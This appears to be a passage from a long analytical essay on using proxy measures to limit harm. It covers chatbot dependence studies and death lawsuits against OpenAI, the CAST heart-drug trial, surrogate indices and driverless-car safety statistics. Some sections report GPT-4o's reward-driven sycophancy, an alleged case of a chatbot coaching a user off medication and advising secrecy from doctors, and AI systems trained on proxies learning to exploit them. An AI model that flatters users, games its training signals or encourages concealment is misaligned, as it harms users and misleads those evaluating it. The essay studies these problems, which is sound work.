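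Rare conditions are hard to count this way. OpenAI acknowledges it has to accept some false alarms to find a useful share of the real cases. Suppose a classifier detects 90% of heavily attached users and wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 of the others. If the true rate were 0.056%, the classifier would flag 0.15% of users, and two thirds of them would be false alarms. In the post, OpenAI doesn't give the classifiers' error rates or explain whether it corrected its estimates for them, but it warns that small changes in method could change the numbers substantially.

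Even a perfect count wouldn't show whether the conversations caused harm. Someone who talks to ChatGPT about suicide may already have been in crisis, and the conversation may have helped, harmed or made no difference. To find out, OpenAI would need to follow these people and compare them with similar people who used a different chatbot or none. The count could also rise because more people in distress were looking for help, which would be a good sign.

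OpenAI also reports that after an update, GPT-5, GPT-4o's successor, gave 65% to 80% fewer replies that fell short of the company's guidelines in these areas. On a set of difficult conversations about emotional reliance, the share of replies that met the guidelines rose from 50% to 97%. These figures measure the chatbot's behaviour, not what happened to users afterwards. The standard is also uncertain, since clinicians who judged the same replies agreed only 71% to 77% of the time.

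### A year with AI companions

In *Living with AI Companions*, a longer study that appeared in September 2026, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters. They surveyed 439 of these users again about a year later. The researchers measured how intensively people used the chatbots, how much they treated them as companions and how much they confided in them.

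People who used the chatbots intensively at the start tended to use them more for companionship and confide in them more a year later, even after accounting for how much they did both at the start. Zhang and colleagues conclude that people can drift into relationships with chatbots without having looked for them. A check at sign-up based on why someone wants a chatbot would miss these people.

Heavier use at the second survey was associated with lower well-being, mainly because heavier users spent less time with people in person. In standardised units, a one-unit increase in intensity of use was associated with 0.17 units less time with people, and each unit of time with people was associated with about 0.14 units more well-being. Multiplying the two gives a well-being loss of roughly 0.02 units, which is very small for an average user.

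The study also provides weaker evidence of delayed harm than its length suggests. Only the second survey measured time with other people, which is meant to link later use to later well-being, and it measured all three at once. An unhappy person might avoid company and turn to a chatbot, which would produce the same pattern. Use at the start had no significant direct link with well-being a year later, only an indirect one through continued use.

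Nearly 63% of the original participants did not return, mostly because they had left the recruitment website. Participants who had used chatbots most intensively and those with higher well-being were less likely to return. Zhang and colleagues adjust for this statistically, but no adjustment can show what happened to the missing people. An operator that relied on follow-up surveys to enforce a harm limit would have the same problem, and might lose contact with the users it most needed to hear from.

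Their main point about safety is that a pattern of use can be harmful even when no single exchange in it is. They therefore criticise safeguards that screen mainly for dangerous content, and designs that treat time spent with a chatbot as a sign of success.

### Deaths before the courts

Each lawsuit over a death raises the question of what caused that one person's death. A California state judge is handling a group of these lawsuits together as the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). The group had grown to 33 lawsuits by 1 December 2026, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). In August the judge approved the lawyers who will lead the plaintiffs' side, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). Eight state attorneys general sued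 OpenAI separately on 14 October. The states accuse the company of marketing ChatGPT as safe while exposing children and other vulnerable users to serious risks, as Taylor, Friedman and Matelis report in *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (2026).

One of the 33 cases concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died by suicide in April 2026. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) reports his parents' account. In January he asked ChatGPT whether Stoicism was a cult. Over the next three months, they allege, the chatbot led him from Marcus Aurelius to Nietzsche and nihilism and reinforced troubling ideas about life and death. On 30 March he asked it directly about ending his life, and he died 23 days later.

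A filter on single messages could have caught the question on 30 March. The earlier conversations are much harder to judge, because many teenagers read Nietzsche and come to no harm. A check of his history would have had to distinguish him from those teenagers before he mentioned suicide.

Other cases involve replies that a filter could in principle have stopped. The parents of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old engineer with epilepsy, allege that GPT-4o planned her withdrawal from her medication over about 25 days and encouraged her to hide it from her doctors. They argue that OpenAI should have barred the model from giving prescription advice, just as it bars it from reproducing copyrighted text, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*. The complaint also describes her growing reliance on the chatbot, with 10,761 messages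 in September 2025, or about 360 a day. The medical findings don't establish that ChatGPT caused her death, according to IBTimes UK's *Woman, 31, Tragically Passes After ChatGPT Allegedly Assures Her*. OpenAI replies that newer models are better at recognising when somebody needs urgent care.

In the case of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died in 2025, OpenAI argues that his own misuse of ChatGPT caused or contributed to the harm, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*. To settle such a dispute over causation, a court has to consider what would have happened without the chatbot.

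OpenAI had a warning before the school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, which led to 41 lawsuits. Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026) reports that OpenAI's safety system had flagged the attacker's account for conversations about gun violence. OpenAI closed the account in June 2025 but did not tell the police because it judged that the case fell below its threshold for doing so. The attacker killed eight people the following February. The plaintiffs say two employees had recommended contacting the authorities.

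In November 2026 OpenAI asked a federal judge to dismiss these lawsuits, partly on free speech grounds. The judge will hear its separate request to move the litigation to British Columbia on 17 December. OpenAI's lawyers also said that the account's use had fallen from about 30 messages a day to about three in the months before the attack, and that none of the messages mentioned the school. If that is true, a check that measured risk by the amount of use would have shown risk falling as the attack approached.

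These cases can show that particular warning signs existed and what OpenAI did about them, but not how common such harm is, because people don't sue if a chatbot helped them or if they had the same conversations and were fine.

### The case against short-term signals

Denton and colleagues at Google argue that these problems result from how companies train chatbots. Companies rely on judgements that people make during or just after a conversation, and so assume that what users prefer now reliably indicates what will benefit them later. The researchers call this neglect of later consequences "alignment myopia".

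Their argument depends on the benefits of chatbots being easier to see than the harms. They compare the immediate benefits with the possible long-term harms in four areas of life (thinking, relationships, emotions, and identity and agency). A user who feels less lonely tonight can show this in a rating. If the same user finds it harder to tolerate disagreement with friends six months later, nobody connects this with a particular reply, and training never takes it into account. Training therefore rewards behaviour that produces the benefit, even if it also causes the harm.

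They warn that measuring over a longer period isn't enough if the measure stays the same. Recommendation systems once maximised clicks. Platforms later switched to "long-term value", but in practice this usually meant whether people kept using the platform, which dependent users also do.

The GPT-4o episode supports part of this argument, since a reward based on users' immediate reactions contributed to the model's sycophancy. But it also shows that training involves more than short-term approval, because OpenAI's main reward signal had been restraining sycophancy and its published guidelines already discouraged it. Denton and colleagues acknowledge that some methods train models on written principles, but object that these methods still mostly evaluate isolated replies.

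The evidence for the long-term harms is uneven. Their paper reviews other people's research and reports no new experiment, and some of the findings it cites are correlations like those above. They concede that training is only one of several causes, and that long-term outcomes are hard to attribute to a model's behaviour because so much else happens in users' lives. They call for methods that turn long-term studies into training objectives, but do not supply one. Simulated hindsight is one candidate, but it would require simulating friendships. A faster proxy, such as a classifier's score for dependence, would first need validation.

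### Benefits, and what to compare them with

Chatbots also help people, sometimes for longer than one conversation. The review *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes experiments in which talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness, right away and over a week. The companion worked better than watching YouTube, journaling or talking to a practical AI assistant, and about as well as talking to a human stranger. In a six-week study, college students with a companion app designed for wellness improved more in well-being than students without it.

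In another study in the review, texting an AI companion every day reduced loneliness less than texting a randomly chosen fellow participant. The human pairs had some advantage because they had met briefly beforehand. Even so, the results suggest that a chatbot can be better than a video and worse than a person. Whether it does harm then depends on what the user would otherwise do, such as spend the evening alone or call a friend.

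Denton and colleagues likewise report that companion chatbots can improve long-term well-being for people who already have a moderate social network, and that rehearsing a difficult conversation can make the real one easier. A uniform limit on use would remove these benefits along with the harm. But these studies are too short to rule out the harms that Denton and colleagues worry will build up slowly.

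### Overriding what users want

If a company acted on a prediction that a user would be better off with less conversation, it could be accused of paternalistically replacing an adult's judgement with its own. Denton and colleagues accept that standards of well-being differ between people and cultures. They do not want developers to impose one fixed idea of welfare, and ask them to state whose welfare they are optimising, over what period and by which values.

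In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) question whether a chatbot can simply respect what people want. People have momentary wants, practical goals, commitments about who they are and general values, and these often conflict. A student may want an essay finished tonight but also want to become a good writer, and a chatbot that writes the essay serves the first wish but hinders the second. Using a chatbot can also change what people want, so one that constantly agrees with its user may make them want more agreement. Kanwal and Tran propose judging a system by how it influences the development of people's preferences, including whether people would endorse the changes on reflection.

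This weakens the charge of paternalism but doesn't remove it. If a chatbot can shape what people want, it can also shape what they endorse on reflection, so a contented user might be well served or merely dependent. Asking people about their preferences can also influence their answers, as Kanwal and Tran point out. A safer basis for intervening is a limit users set in advance, such as an hour a day, because the system then enforces their own judgement. But people who don't see a problem coming are unlikely to set a limit, and children may need protection they haven't chosen.

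Interventions can also do harm. If two thirds of the users a classifier flags are false alarms, as in the example above, most of the people the chatbot urges to see their friends don't need the advice. Fang and colleagues suggest studying a chatbot that becomes more emotionally distant as someone uses it more. Their trial gives a reason to test this carefully. Among people who spent longer chatting each day, those who had the neutral voice had less contact with other people and more problematic use of the chatbot than those who had text.

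## Heart drugs judged by heartbeat irregularities instead of deaths

Medicine has the longest record of comparing proxies with the harm they stand for. Drug trials often use an early measurement, such as blood pressure or tumour size, in place of survival. Doctors call this a surrogate endpoint. For some surrogates, later trials have also counted deaths. One of the best-known failures of a surrogate involved drugs that steadied the heartbeat.

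### Why doctors expected fewer deaths

Many people who survive a heart attack have ventricular premature beats, extra beats that start in the heart's lower chambers. Patients with more of them die at about four times the rate of others. By the 1980s, doctors had drugs that suppressed these beats very effectively, including encainide, flecainide and moricizine. As DeMets and Friedman recount in *The Data Monitoring Experience in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, many therefore believed the drugs would save lives, although earlier trials had not shown this.

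The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved encainide and flecainide for serious rhythm disorders, but doctors also prescribed them for mild ones. *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (Maloney, 1989) cites the manufacturers' estimate that more than 200,000 people in the United States were taking one of the two drugs. According to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), many doctors thought the drugs so obviously worked that comparing them with a placebo would be unethical.

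### A trial of patients in whom the drugs had worked

In June 1987, the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) began enrolling heart attack survivors who had at least six premature beats an hour and few or no symptoms from them. Each patient first tried one or more of the three drugs while wearing a portable heart monitor. According to *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, a summary by the trial's sponsor, patients continued only if a drug suppressed at least 80% of their premature beats and 90% of their short runs of rapid beats. The investigators then randomly assigned each of these patients to that drug or a placebo.

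This first stage worked like a pre-action check based on a proxy. Of 2,309 patients, 1,727 passed, and the investigators excluded anyone whose heartbeat got worse. Everyone in the main comparison had therefore already shown the improvement that was supposed to prevent death.

The investigators published the first results in *Preliminary report* (1989). After an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients on encainide or flecainide had died (7.7%), compared with 22 of the 725 on a placebo (3.0%). The final analysis in 1991 included late reports and a few more patients. NEJM Journal Watch (1991) reports its totals as 63 deaths on the drugs and 26 on the placebo, but DeMets and Friedman's breakdown shows that eight of these 89 patients survived a cardiac arrest.

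| Deaths and cardiac arrests, final analysis | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| From irregular heartbeat | 43 | 16 |
| From other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| From other causes (deaths only) | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 63 | 26 |
| Of these, survived after resuscitation | 7 | 1 |

The drugs increased the kind of death they were supposed to prevent. Non-fatal problems such as fainting and heart failure were about equally common in both groups, so checking for those would not have revealed the danger either.

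More than 200,000 people were using the drugs, yet it took a trial of 1,455 patients to reveal the harm. Some heart attack survivors die suddenly without taking any drug, so a doctor whose patient died had little reason to suspect the treatment. Researchers could detect the extra deaths only by comparing patients who took the drugs with a group who did not.

### How the trial stopped

The original design tested only for a benefit. Before the trial began, its independent safety board added a limit for harm as a guide to when to consider stopping. In September 1988 the board saw 19 sudden deaths in one group and 3 in the other, but its members had chosen not to know which group was taking the drugs. The 22 deaths were only about 5% of the number they expected by the end of the trial, so they decided to wait.

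The difference in deaths was already past the limit for harm, but some deaths had not yet reached the database. With the late reports included, the count for that date was 22 to 10, which was within the limit. Even in a closely monitored trial with death as the outcome, the evidence was months behind the events and misleading at first.

The gap kept growing, and in April 1989 the board recommended stopping encainide and flecainide, when only 15% of the planned number of deaths had occurred. Moricizine continued because few patients had taken it and its early results were slightly favourable. The investigators also changed the first stage, which tested whether the drug reduced heartbeat irregularities. Previously everyone had taken an active drug during this stage, so there was no comparison group for any deaths. Now half the patients received a placebo for the first two weeks. During those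 two weeks, 17 patients on moricizine died suddenly, compared with 3 on the placebo. The board ended that part of the trial in July 1991, by which time a benefit from longer treatment also looked very unlikely.

### What a valid surrogate requires

A few months before the first results appeared, the statistician Ross Prentice had set out what a surrogate must do. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, defines it as a measurement for which a test of whether the treatment has any effect is also a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome. Let $\lambda_T$ be the rate at which the true outcome, such as death, occurs at time t among people who have not yet had it. Let S(t) be the history of the surrogate up to that time and x the treatment. His two main conditions are

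$$\lambda_T(t;\,S(t),x)=\lambda_T(t;\,S(t)) \quad\text{and}\quad \lambda_T(t;\,S(t))\neq\lambda_T(t).$$

The equation on the left means that once we know a patient's surrogate history, also knowing which treatment they received doesn't change our estimate of their risk, so the surrogate has to capture the treatment's whole effect. The condition on the right requires the surrogate to predict the outcome. Prentice also excludes the unusual case in which a treatment changes the surrogate but the effects of those changes on average risk exactly cancel out.

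Correlation satisfies only the condition on the right. The following invented example has 1,000 patients in each group.

| | Without the drug | With the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with a steady heartbeat | 200 | 800 |
| Death rate among them | 1% | 7% |
| Patients with frequent premature beats | 800 | 200 |
| Death rate among them | 4% | 10% |
| Total deaths | 34 | 76 |

The drug steadies the heartbeat of 600 more patients, and patients with a steady heartbeat die less often in both groups. Someone who knew only the heartbeat recordings and the death rates without the drug would predict 16 deaths with it. The actual number is 76, because the drug also raises everyone's risk by six percentage points in some other way. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* defines it as a situation in which a treatment improves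 the surrogate (here, the heartbeat) but worsens the true outcome, even though a better surrogate is associated with a better outcome.

A stronger correlation would not remove the problem. Suppose a patient's remaining years of life equal some heart score without a drug, and five less than that score with the drug. The score predicts survival perfectly in both groups, but if the drug raises each patient's score by 3 points, it shortens each patient's life by two years. Baker and Kramer (2003), in *A perfect correlate does not a surrogate make*, reach the same general conclusion and warn against relying on such a surrogate even in early trials.

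*Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials* (Fleming and DeMets, 1996) describes several ways a surrogate can fail. Premature beats might only be a sign of a damaged heart, so suppressing them would not repair the damage. Or they might be one of several causes of death, and the drug might affect only that one. Fleming and DeMets think it even more likely, in general, that a drug does harm through a mechanism unrelated to the disease. They can only speculate about which explanation applies to the drugs in CAST.

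A proxy can also look better because the patients who are hardest to help have died. *Outcome based subgroup analysis* re-examines a six-week trial of lorcainide, another drug for irregular heartbeat. At the end, 2 of the 24 remaining patients in the lorcainide group had severe irregularities, compared with 13 of 34 in the placebo group. But 9 patients on lorcainide had died, compared with 1 on placebo. If all ten had severe irregularities, counting them would raise the rate from 8% to 33% in the lorcainide group and from 38% to 40% in the placebo group. The trial's investigators concluded that lorcainide was effective against irregular heartbeats and noted that they had not designed the study to measure survival.

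### A surrogate for one treatment may fail for another

Prentice's definition applies only to the treatments under comparison. He expects blood pressure to work as a proxy when comparing some blood pressure drugs, but not drugs that lower cholesterol. Fleming and DeMets show that a proxy's reliability can differ even among drugs with the same target. Across 50 trials of various cholesterol-lowering treatments, cholesterol fell by an average of 10% and deaths from coronary heart disease by 9%, but deaths from other causes rose by 24% and total deaths by 1%. Cholesterol was therefore a misleading proxy for these treatments as a group. It correctly indicated a benefit for simvastatin, a later drug that lowered cholesterol by 25% and total deaths by 30%.

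It can also be hard to decide what a surrogate should include. Prentice considers whether trials of breast cancer screening could count diagnoses of advanced cancer instead of deaths. For this to work, women without that diagnosis would need the same death rate whether or not they had been screened, so "advanced" would have to include nearly every dangerous cancer. Women with the diagnosis would also need the same death rate in both groups. This requires a narrow definition, because screening may catch some of these cancers while they are easier to treat.

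Checking Prentice's criteria requires data on the surrogate, the treatment and the true outcome together, which usually means running the long trial that the surrogate was meant to replace. The guideline *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* therefore calls the criteria conceptually important but of limited practical use.

### Combining several early measurements

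Even a surrogate that meets Prentice's definition is only guaranteed to show whether a treatment has an effect, while a harm constraint needs the size of the effect. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, estimate it by combining several early measurements. They need two sets of data. One comes from an experiment that has recorded the treatment and the early measurements S, but not yet the late outcome Y. The other consists of older records that contain S and Y but not the treatment. From the older records, they calculate the average late outcome for people with given early measurements and background characteristics X:

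$$\mu(s,x)=E[Y\mid S=s,\,X=x].$$

This forecast is the surrogate index. In a randomised experiment, the estimated effect on Y is the average index in the treated group minus the average in the control group.

For example, suppose smaller classes raise pupils' maths scores by 4 points and their reading scores by 2. If older records show a graduation rate 0.5 percentage points higher for each extra maths point and 0.3 percentage points higher for each extra reading point, the forecast effect on graduation is 4 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.3 = 2.6 percentage points.

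The method depends on three assumptions. Treatment in the experiment must be as good as random, given what the researchers know about the participants. The early measurements must capture the treatment's whole effect on the late outcome, as Prentice required. Athey and colleagues add comparability: people with the same early measurements and background must have the same distribution of late outcomes in the experiment as in the older records. Using several measurements makes the second assumption more plausible, because a single maths score misses any effect of a smaller class on reading or social skills. But researchers cannot tell from these two data sets alone whether the assumptions hold.

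### A test with nine years of job records

Athey and colleagues tried the index on a programme that helped Californian welfare recipients find work in the 1980s. In Riverside, researchers had randomly assigned 4,405 people to the programme and 1,040 to a control group, then followed them for nine years. The programme increased the average quarterly employment rate over that period by 6.4 percentage points. Athey and colleagues tried to recover that figure without the later Riverside results. They used early measurements of employment, earnings and welfare payments, along with older records of 13,725 people at three other sites.

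| Quarters of early data | Effect on employment so far (percentage points) | Surrogate index's estimate of the nine-year effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| 24 | 8.5 | 6.4 |

After six quarters the index was close to the true effect, while the simple early effect was nearly twice as large because the programme's benefit later faded. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), which covers how companies test product changes, calls this kind of simple estimate an "autosurrogate", a short-run effect used to estimate the same measure's long-run effect.

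The index's standard error at six quarters was 0.6 points, half that of the nine-year experiment. It is smaller because the index leaves out variation in the outcome that the early measurements don't predict, which helps most when the outcome is rare or noisy. But the standard error doesn't account for the possibility that the index's assumptions are wrong.

Athey and colleagues had the full data, so they could test those assumptions. With three or fewer quarters of early measurements, the programme still affected later employment in ways the measurements missed. With six quarters, they found no sign of this. But the comparability assumption failed. Given the same early measurements and background, the employment rate in Riverside was about 1.1 percentage points lower than elsewhere, a statistically significant difference. The estimate could still be accurate, because an error that is the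 same for everyone cancels out when we subtract the control group from the treated group. An error that grew with the treatment's effect on the early measurements would not cancel out.

The estimate depends heavily on its assumptions. Without the assumption that six quarters of measurements capture the whole effect, the data allow any effect from −18.6 to +12.4 percentage points. Without the comparability assumption, the range is −7.6 to +19.4 points. In both cases, the data alone can't show whether the programme helped or hurt.

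Athey and colleagues also work out a middle course that a harm constraint could use. If the treatment's effect outside the early measurements is at most d in either direction, and the other assumptions hold, the index is wrong by at most d. A cautious check would add d to the forecast harm before comparing it with the limit. Someone still has to choose d, and before CAST most doctors would probably have chosen a number close to zero. A pilot study of about 500 patients had found no major toxicity.

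The choice of six quarters has the same difficulty, because Athey and colleagues could confirm it only by already having the nine-year results. They propose a public library of indices that have matched long-term results, so that later studies of similar programmes can reuse them. In a commercial setting, *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) compared an index with customers' actual revenue over 18 months. After the first month, the index and actual revenue gave indistinguishable estimates of a treatment's effect. A targeting policy based directly on one to six months of revenue did not detectably improve on existing practice.

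### Approving first and confirming later

When patients can't wait for a long trial, a regulator can provisionally approve a drug based on a proxy. The FDA's accelerated approval programme lets a company sell a drug for a serious disease based on its effect on a proxy that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit. The company must then run a trial to confirm the benefit, and the FDA can withdraw the approval if the trial fails.

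Fleming and DeMets describe a similar conditional approval. Flosequinan, a heart failure drug, improved patients' ability to exercise. The FDA approved it for people who did not respond to other drugs or could not tolerate them, on condition that a trial measured its effect on total mortality. The trial found that flosequinan raised the risk of death by 43%, and the manufacturer withdrew it. Encainide and flecainide, by contrast, had come into wide use without a trial of their effect on survival.

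A provisionally approved drug can still harm patients while the trial is running, but a regulator can limit how many take it. In the first CAST results, the drugs caused about 4.6 additional deaths per 100 patients. If a regulator feared an effect of that size and would accept at most 50 deaths from a mistaken approval, it could allow about 1,100 patients to take the drug before the results arrived. An AI developer could limit the number of users of a new system in the same way.

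Approval can also make it harder to recruit people for the confirming trial. The doctors who objected to CAST believed in the proxy so strongly that they saw no need to test it, and approval is likely to strengthen that belief. Patients who can get the drug from their own doctor have less reason to risk receiving a placebo. It is therefore safer to start the trial before granting approval.

Withdrawing a drug also takes time. Maloney reports that the FDA and the manufacturers warned against using encainide and flecainide for milder rhythm disorders but left the approval for immediately life-threatening ones in place. Many doctors learned of the deaths from newspapers and television, which angered them. The agencies believed that informing doctors first would have taken several months and might have led to more deaths. A company that runs its AI system on its own servers can act much faster,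 as OpenAI did when it restored the previous version of GPT-4o in about a day.

### When the thing being judged adapts

An AI system trained on a proxy changes in response to it, whereas the drug encainide has the same chemistry whatever a trial measures. The system's change undermines two of the surrogate index's three assumptions.

The proxy may no longer capture the system's whole effect. Athey and colleagues describe an advertiser that uses clicks to predict purchases. If its records come from informative advertisements, people who click are often interested in buying, but a clickbait advertisement gets clicks without creating any interest in the product. A drug developer might come across such a gap between proxy and outcome by accident, whereas a system trained to increase clicks will tend to find and exploit it.

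Comparability can also fail, because the older records describe behaviour from before the system adapted. In the shopping study by Liang and colleagues, one assistant was trained with simulated outcomes and another on immediate ratings. The second assistant's ratings did not track customers' true utility, so an index built from the first assistant's records would have been badly wrong for the second.

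A company can still randomly assign users to different versions of a system and reliably learn how each version changes the early measurements. But the experiment doesn't show whether those measurements still predict harm.

Athey and colleagues suggest that using several measurements can reduce the problem. Clickbait raises clicks but probably not the time people spend on the seller's website, and a school that teaches to one test may not raise scores on another. This protection weakens if the system is rewarded for an index that combines the measurements. Suppose each click adds 20 cents to the forecast revenue and each minute on the site adds 10 cents. A confusing page that keeps a visitor searching for five more minutes would raise the forecast by 50 cents without selling anything. Developers can keep some early measurements out of training and use them only to check the forecast. But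 if they repeatedly choose the version of the system that does best on those measurements, the measurements will gradually become targets too.

More measurements also don't help if an unmeasured factor affects both the early and the late outcomes. According to *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024), ignoring such a factor can make a change look better than it is. A company might then adopt a change that increases short-term engagement but causes fewer users to stay.

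Prentice's restriction to the treatments under comparison is especially demanding for software. Moricizine needed its own trial even though researchers already had results for two drugs used for the same purpose. An updated AI system may also differ from the previous version in ways that affect harm. If confirming a proxy takes ten months and the developer updates the system every two months, the first result will apply to a version five updates old.

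## Driverless cars: showing that rare crashes have become rarer

The harm from a car crash is usually plain within seconds, so no early measurement has to stand in for it. But nearly every trip ends safely, whether the driver is good or mediocre, and a single trip therefore reveals almost nothing about the risk of the next one. Anyone who wants to limit deaths from driverless cars has to estimate the crash rate over a very large number of miles.

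### Three divided by the number of trials

Suppose every mile carries the same small probability p of a death, independently of every other mile. The probability of driving n miles without a death is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance of happening:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad\text{so}\quad n\ln(1-p)=\ln 0.05\approx -3.$$

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, which gives

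$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

By the statistical rule of three, the true rate of harm could still be 3 in 10,000 after 10,000 harmless trials. It takes 30,000 harmless trials to show that the rate is at most 1 in 10,000. The same arithmetic applies to error rates for checks on a software agent's actions.

*Driving to safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a study from the US research organisation RAND Corporation, applied this reasoning to cars. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. Dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles, the distance a driverless fleet would have to cover without a death to show that it was no more deadly than human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover it. Reported injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so the equivalent injury-free distance is only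 3.9 million miles.

These are minimums, because each death raises the number of miles needed. With one death, the upper limit becomes about 4.7/n and the fleet needs 435 million miles. With two deaths, it needs about 580 million.

### Why a modest improvement takes billions of miles

A clean record of 275 million miles would rule out a death rate above the human one, but a fleet that is only slightly safer than people will have deaths too. If H is the human death rate and A is the fraction by which the fleet improves on it, Kalra and Paddock's formula for the miles needed can be written as

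$$n=\frac{1-A}{A^2H}\,(1.645+0.842)^2.$$

A driverless fleet would have to drive 11 billion miles to show that its death rate is 20% lower, and 215 billion miles to show that it is 5% lower. Both figures assume 95% confidence and an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real.

Over 11 billion miles, human drivers would cause about 124 deaths and the safer fleet about 99. The fleet's count would typically vary by about 10 through luck, so a gap of 25 is unlikely to be due to luck. Over a tenth of that distance, the gap would be 2.5 deaths and the typical variation 3, so nobody could tell whether the gap was due to safer driving or luck. Since the improvement, A, is squared in the formula, halving it roughly quadruples the distance needed to detect it.

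Large improvements are much easier to show. A fleet with an 80% lower death rate would have an 87% chance of passing the test within 580 million miles. This figure comes from an exact calculation, because the formula isn't reliable when deaths are very few.

RAND's assumption about fleet size is also out of date. Waymo runs driverless taxis in several US cities. Its cars had covered more than 220 million driverless miles by the end of March 2026 (Waymo, 2026) and 271.3 million by the end of June. At about 50 million miles a quarter, they would cover 275 million miles in about 16 months.

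### Near misses and simulated crashes

A company can't drive hundreds of millions of miles before it releases its first car, so engineers look at more frequent events, such as near misses. They count an encounter as a near miss if the time to collision drops below some threshold, such as 1.5 seconds. Time to collision is the distance to another road user divided by the speed at which the gap is closing, so a car 20 metres behind another and closing at 10 metres per second has 2 seconds. Engineers also count hard braking and, in cars with a safety driver, disengagements, in which the driver takes over or the system hands back control.

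Each count depends on something besides danger. A nervous safety driver takes over more often than a calm one, and a car can avoid hard braking by braking too late. Hard braking can also be dangerous in itself. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes a Waymo that stopped after detecting a "potential nearby emergency vehicle" that may not have existed, and was then hit from behind by another vehicle.

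Extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large or small observations, offers a way to turn near misses into an estimated crash rate. The theory holds that, under fairly general conditions, the most extreme observations beyond a threshold follow a curve with two adjustable parameters. Let u be the threshold for a near miss and $N_u$ the number of near misses per million miles. If a crash is an encounter whose time to collision reaches zero, then

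$$\text{crashes per million miles}=N_u\left(1+\frac{\xi u}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}.$$

Here σ measures how spread out the near misses are below the threshold, and ξ controls how quickly near misses become rarer as they get more extreme. When ξ is 0, the expression becomes $N_u e^{-u/\sigma}$. Engineers estimate both parameters from the near misses, so they don't need data from crashes.

The result depends very heavily on ξ. Suppose a fleet has 1,000 near misses below 1.5 seconds in every million miles, and σ is 0.2 seconds.

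| ξ | Estimated crashes per million miles |
|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0.001 |
| 0 | 0.55 |
| 0.1 | 3.7 |

With 100 recorded near misses, the standard error of ξ is about 0.1, so the data could hardly distinguish between these rows. A larger sample narrows the range, but the method also assumes that crashes are worse versions of near misses. That fits a car that brakes late for pedestrians, which will have many near misses, but a car that occasionally fails to detect a pedestrian at all may have very few before it hits someone.

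Simulation can help make up for the shortage of real crashes. When a safety driver takes over, engineers can simulate what the car would have done otherwise. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) counted these simulated collisions alongside real ones over 6.1 million miles with safety drivers. That distance was enough to detect moderate to large differences in the rate of minor collisions, but severe collisions were too rare to compare this way. Waymo has also reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona. In simulation, its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These reconstructions include only crashes that people have had, so they can't test for new kinds that driverless cars might introduce.

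A proxy for severe crashes needs checking against severe crashes, just as heartbeat recordings needed checking against deaths. Waymo's record allows one such check. Human drivers on comparable streets have about one serious-injury or fatal crash for every 18 crashes with any injury. Waymo's cars had about 183 injury crashes by June 2026, so at the human ratio about 10 would have been serious, but Waymo counted 3. The milder crashes correctly indicated an improvement but understated it, because Waymo's cars have a different mix of crashes from human drivers. Rear-end collisions account for about half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with a sixth of those expected from human drivers. Another company's cars could have few minor crashes but a disproportionate number of deadly ones, and the same proxy would then make them look safer than they are.

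### What 271 million miles show

Waymo publishes its number of crashes alongside the number that human drivers would be expected to have over the same distance in the same areas. The table covers all driverless miles through June 2026. The counts are calculated from the published reductions, and the intervals are calculated as if the human crash rate were known exactly.

| Outcome | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
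|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash with any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Crash with an airbag deployment | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Crash with a serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |

Luck can't explain differences of this size, even for serious injuries. But the count of 3 could rise, because Waymo classifies serious injuries from police reports and marks a crash as "unknown" until it gets the report.

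The reduction varies by type of crash. Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections fell from an expected 404 to 15, and those involving pedestrians from 93 to 7. Rear-end injury crashes fell only from 169 to 88, probably because a car can do little to avoid being hit from behind. Understanding AI reviewed 78 Waymo crashes with an injury or an airbag deployment between August 2025 and March 2026, and in 48 of them another vehicle had hit the Waymo from behind.

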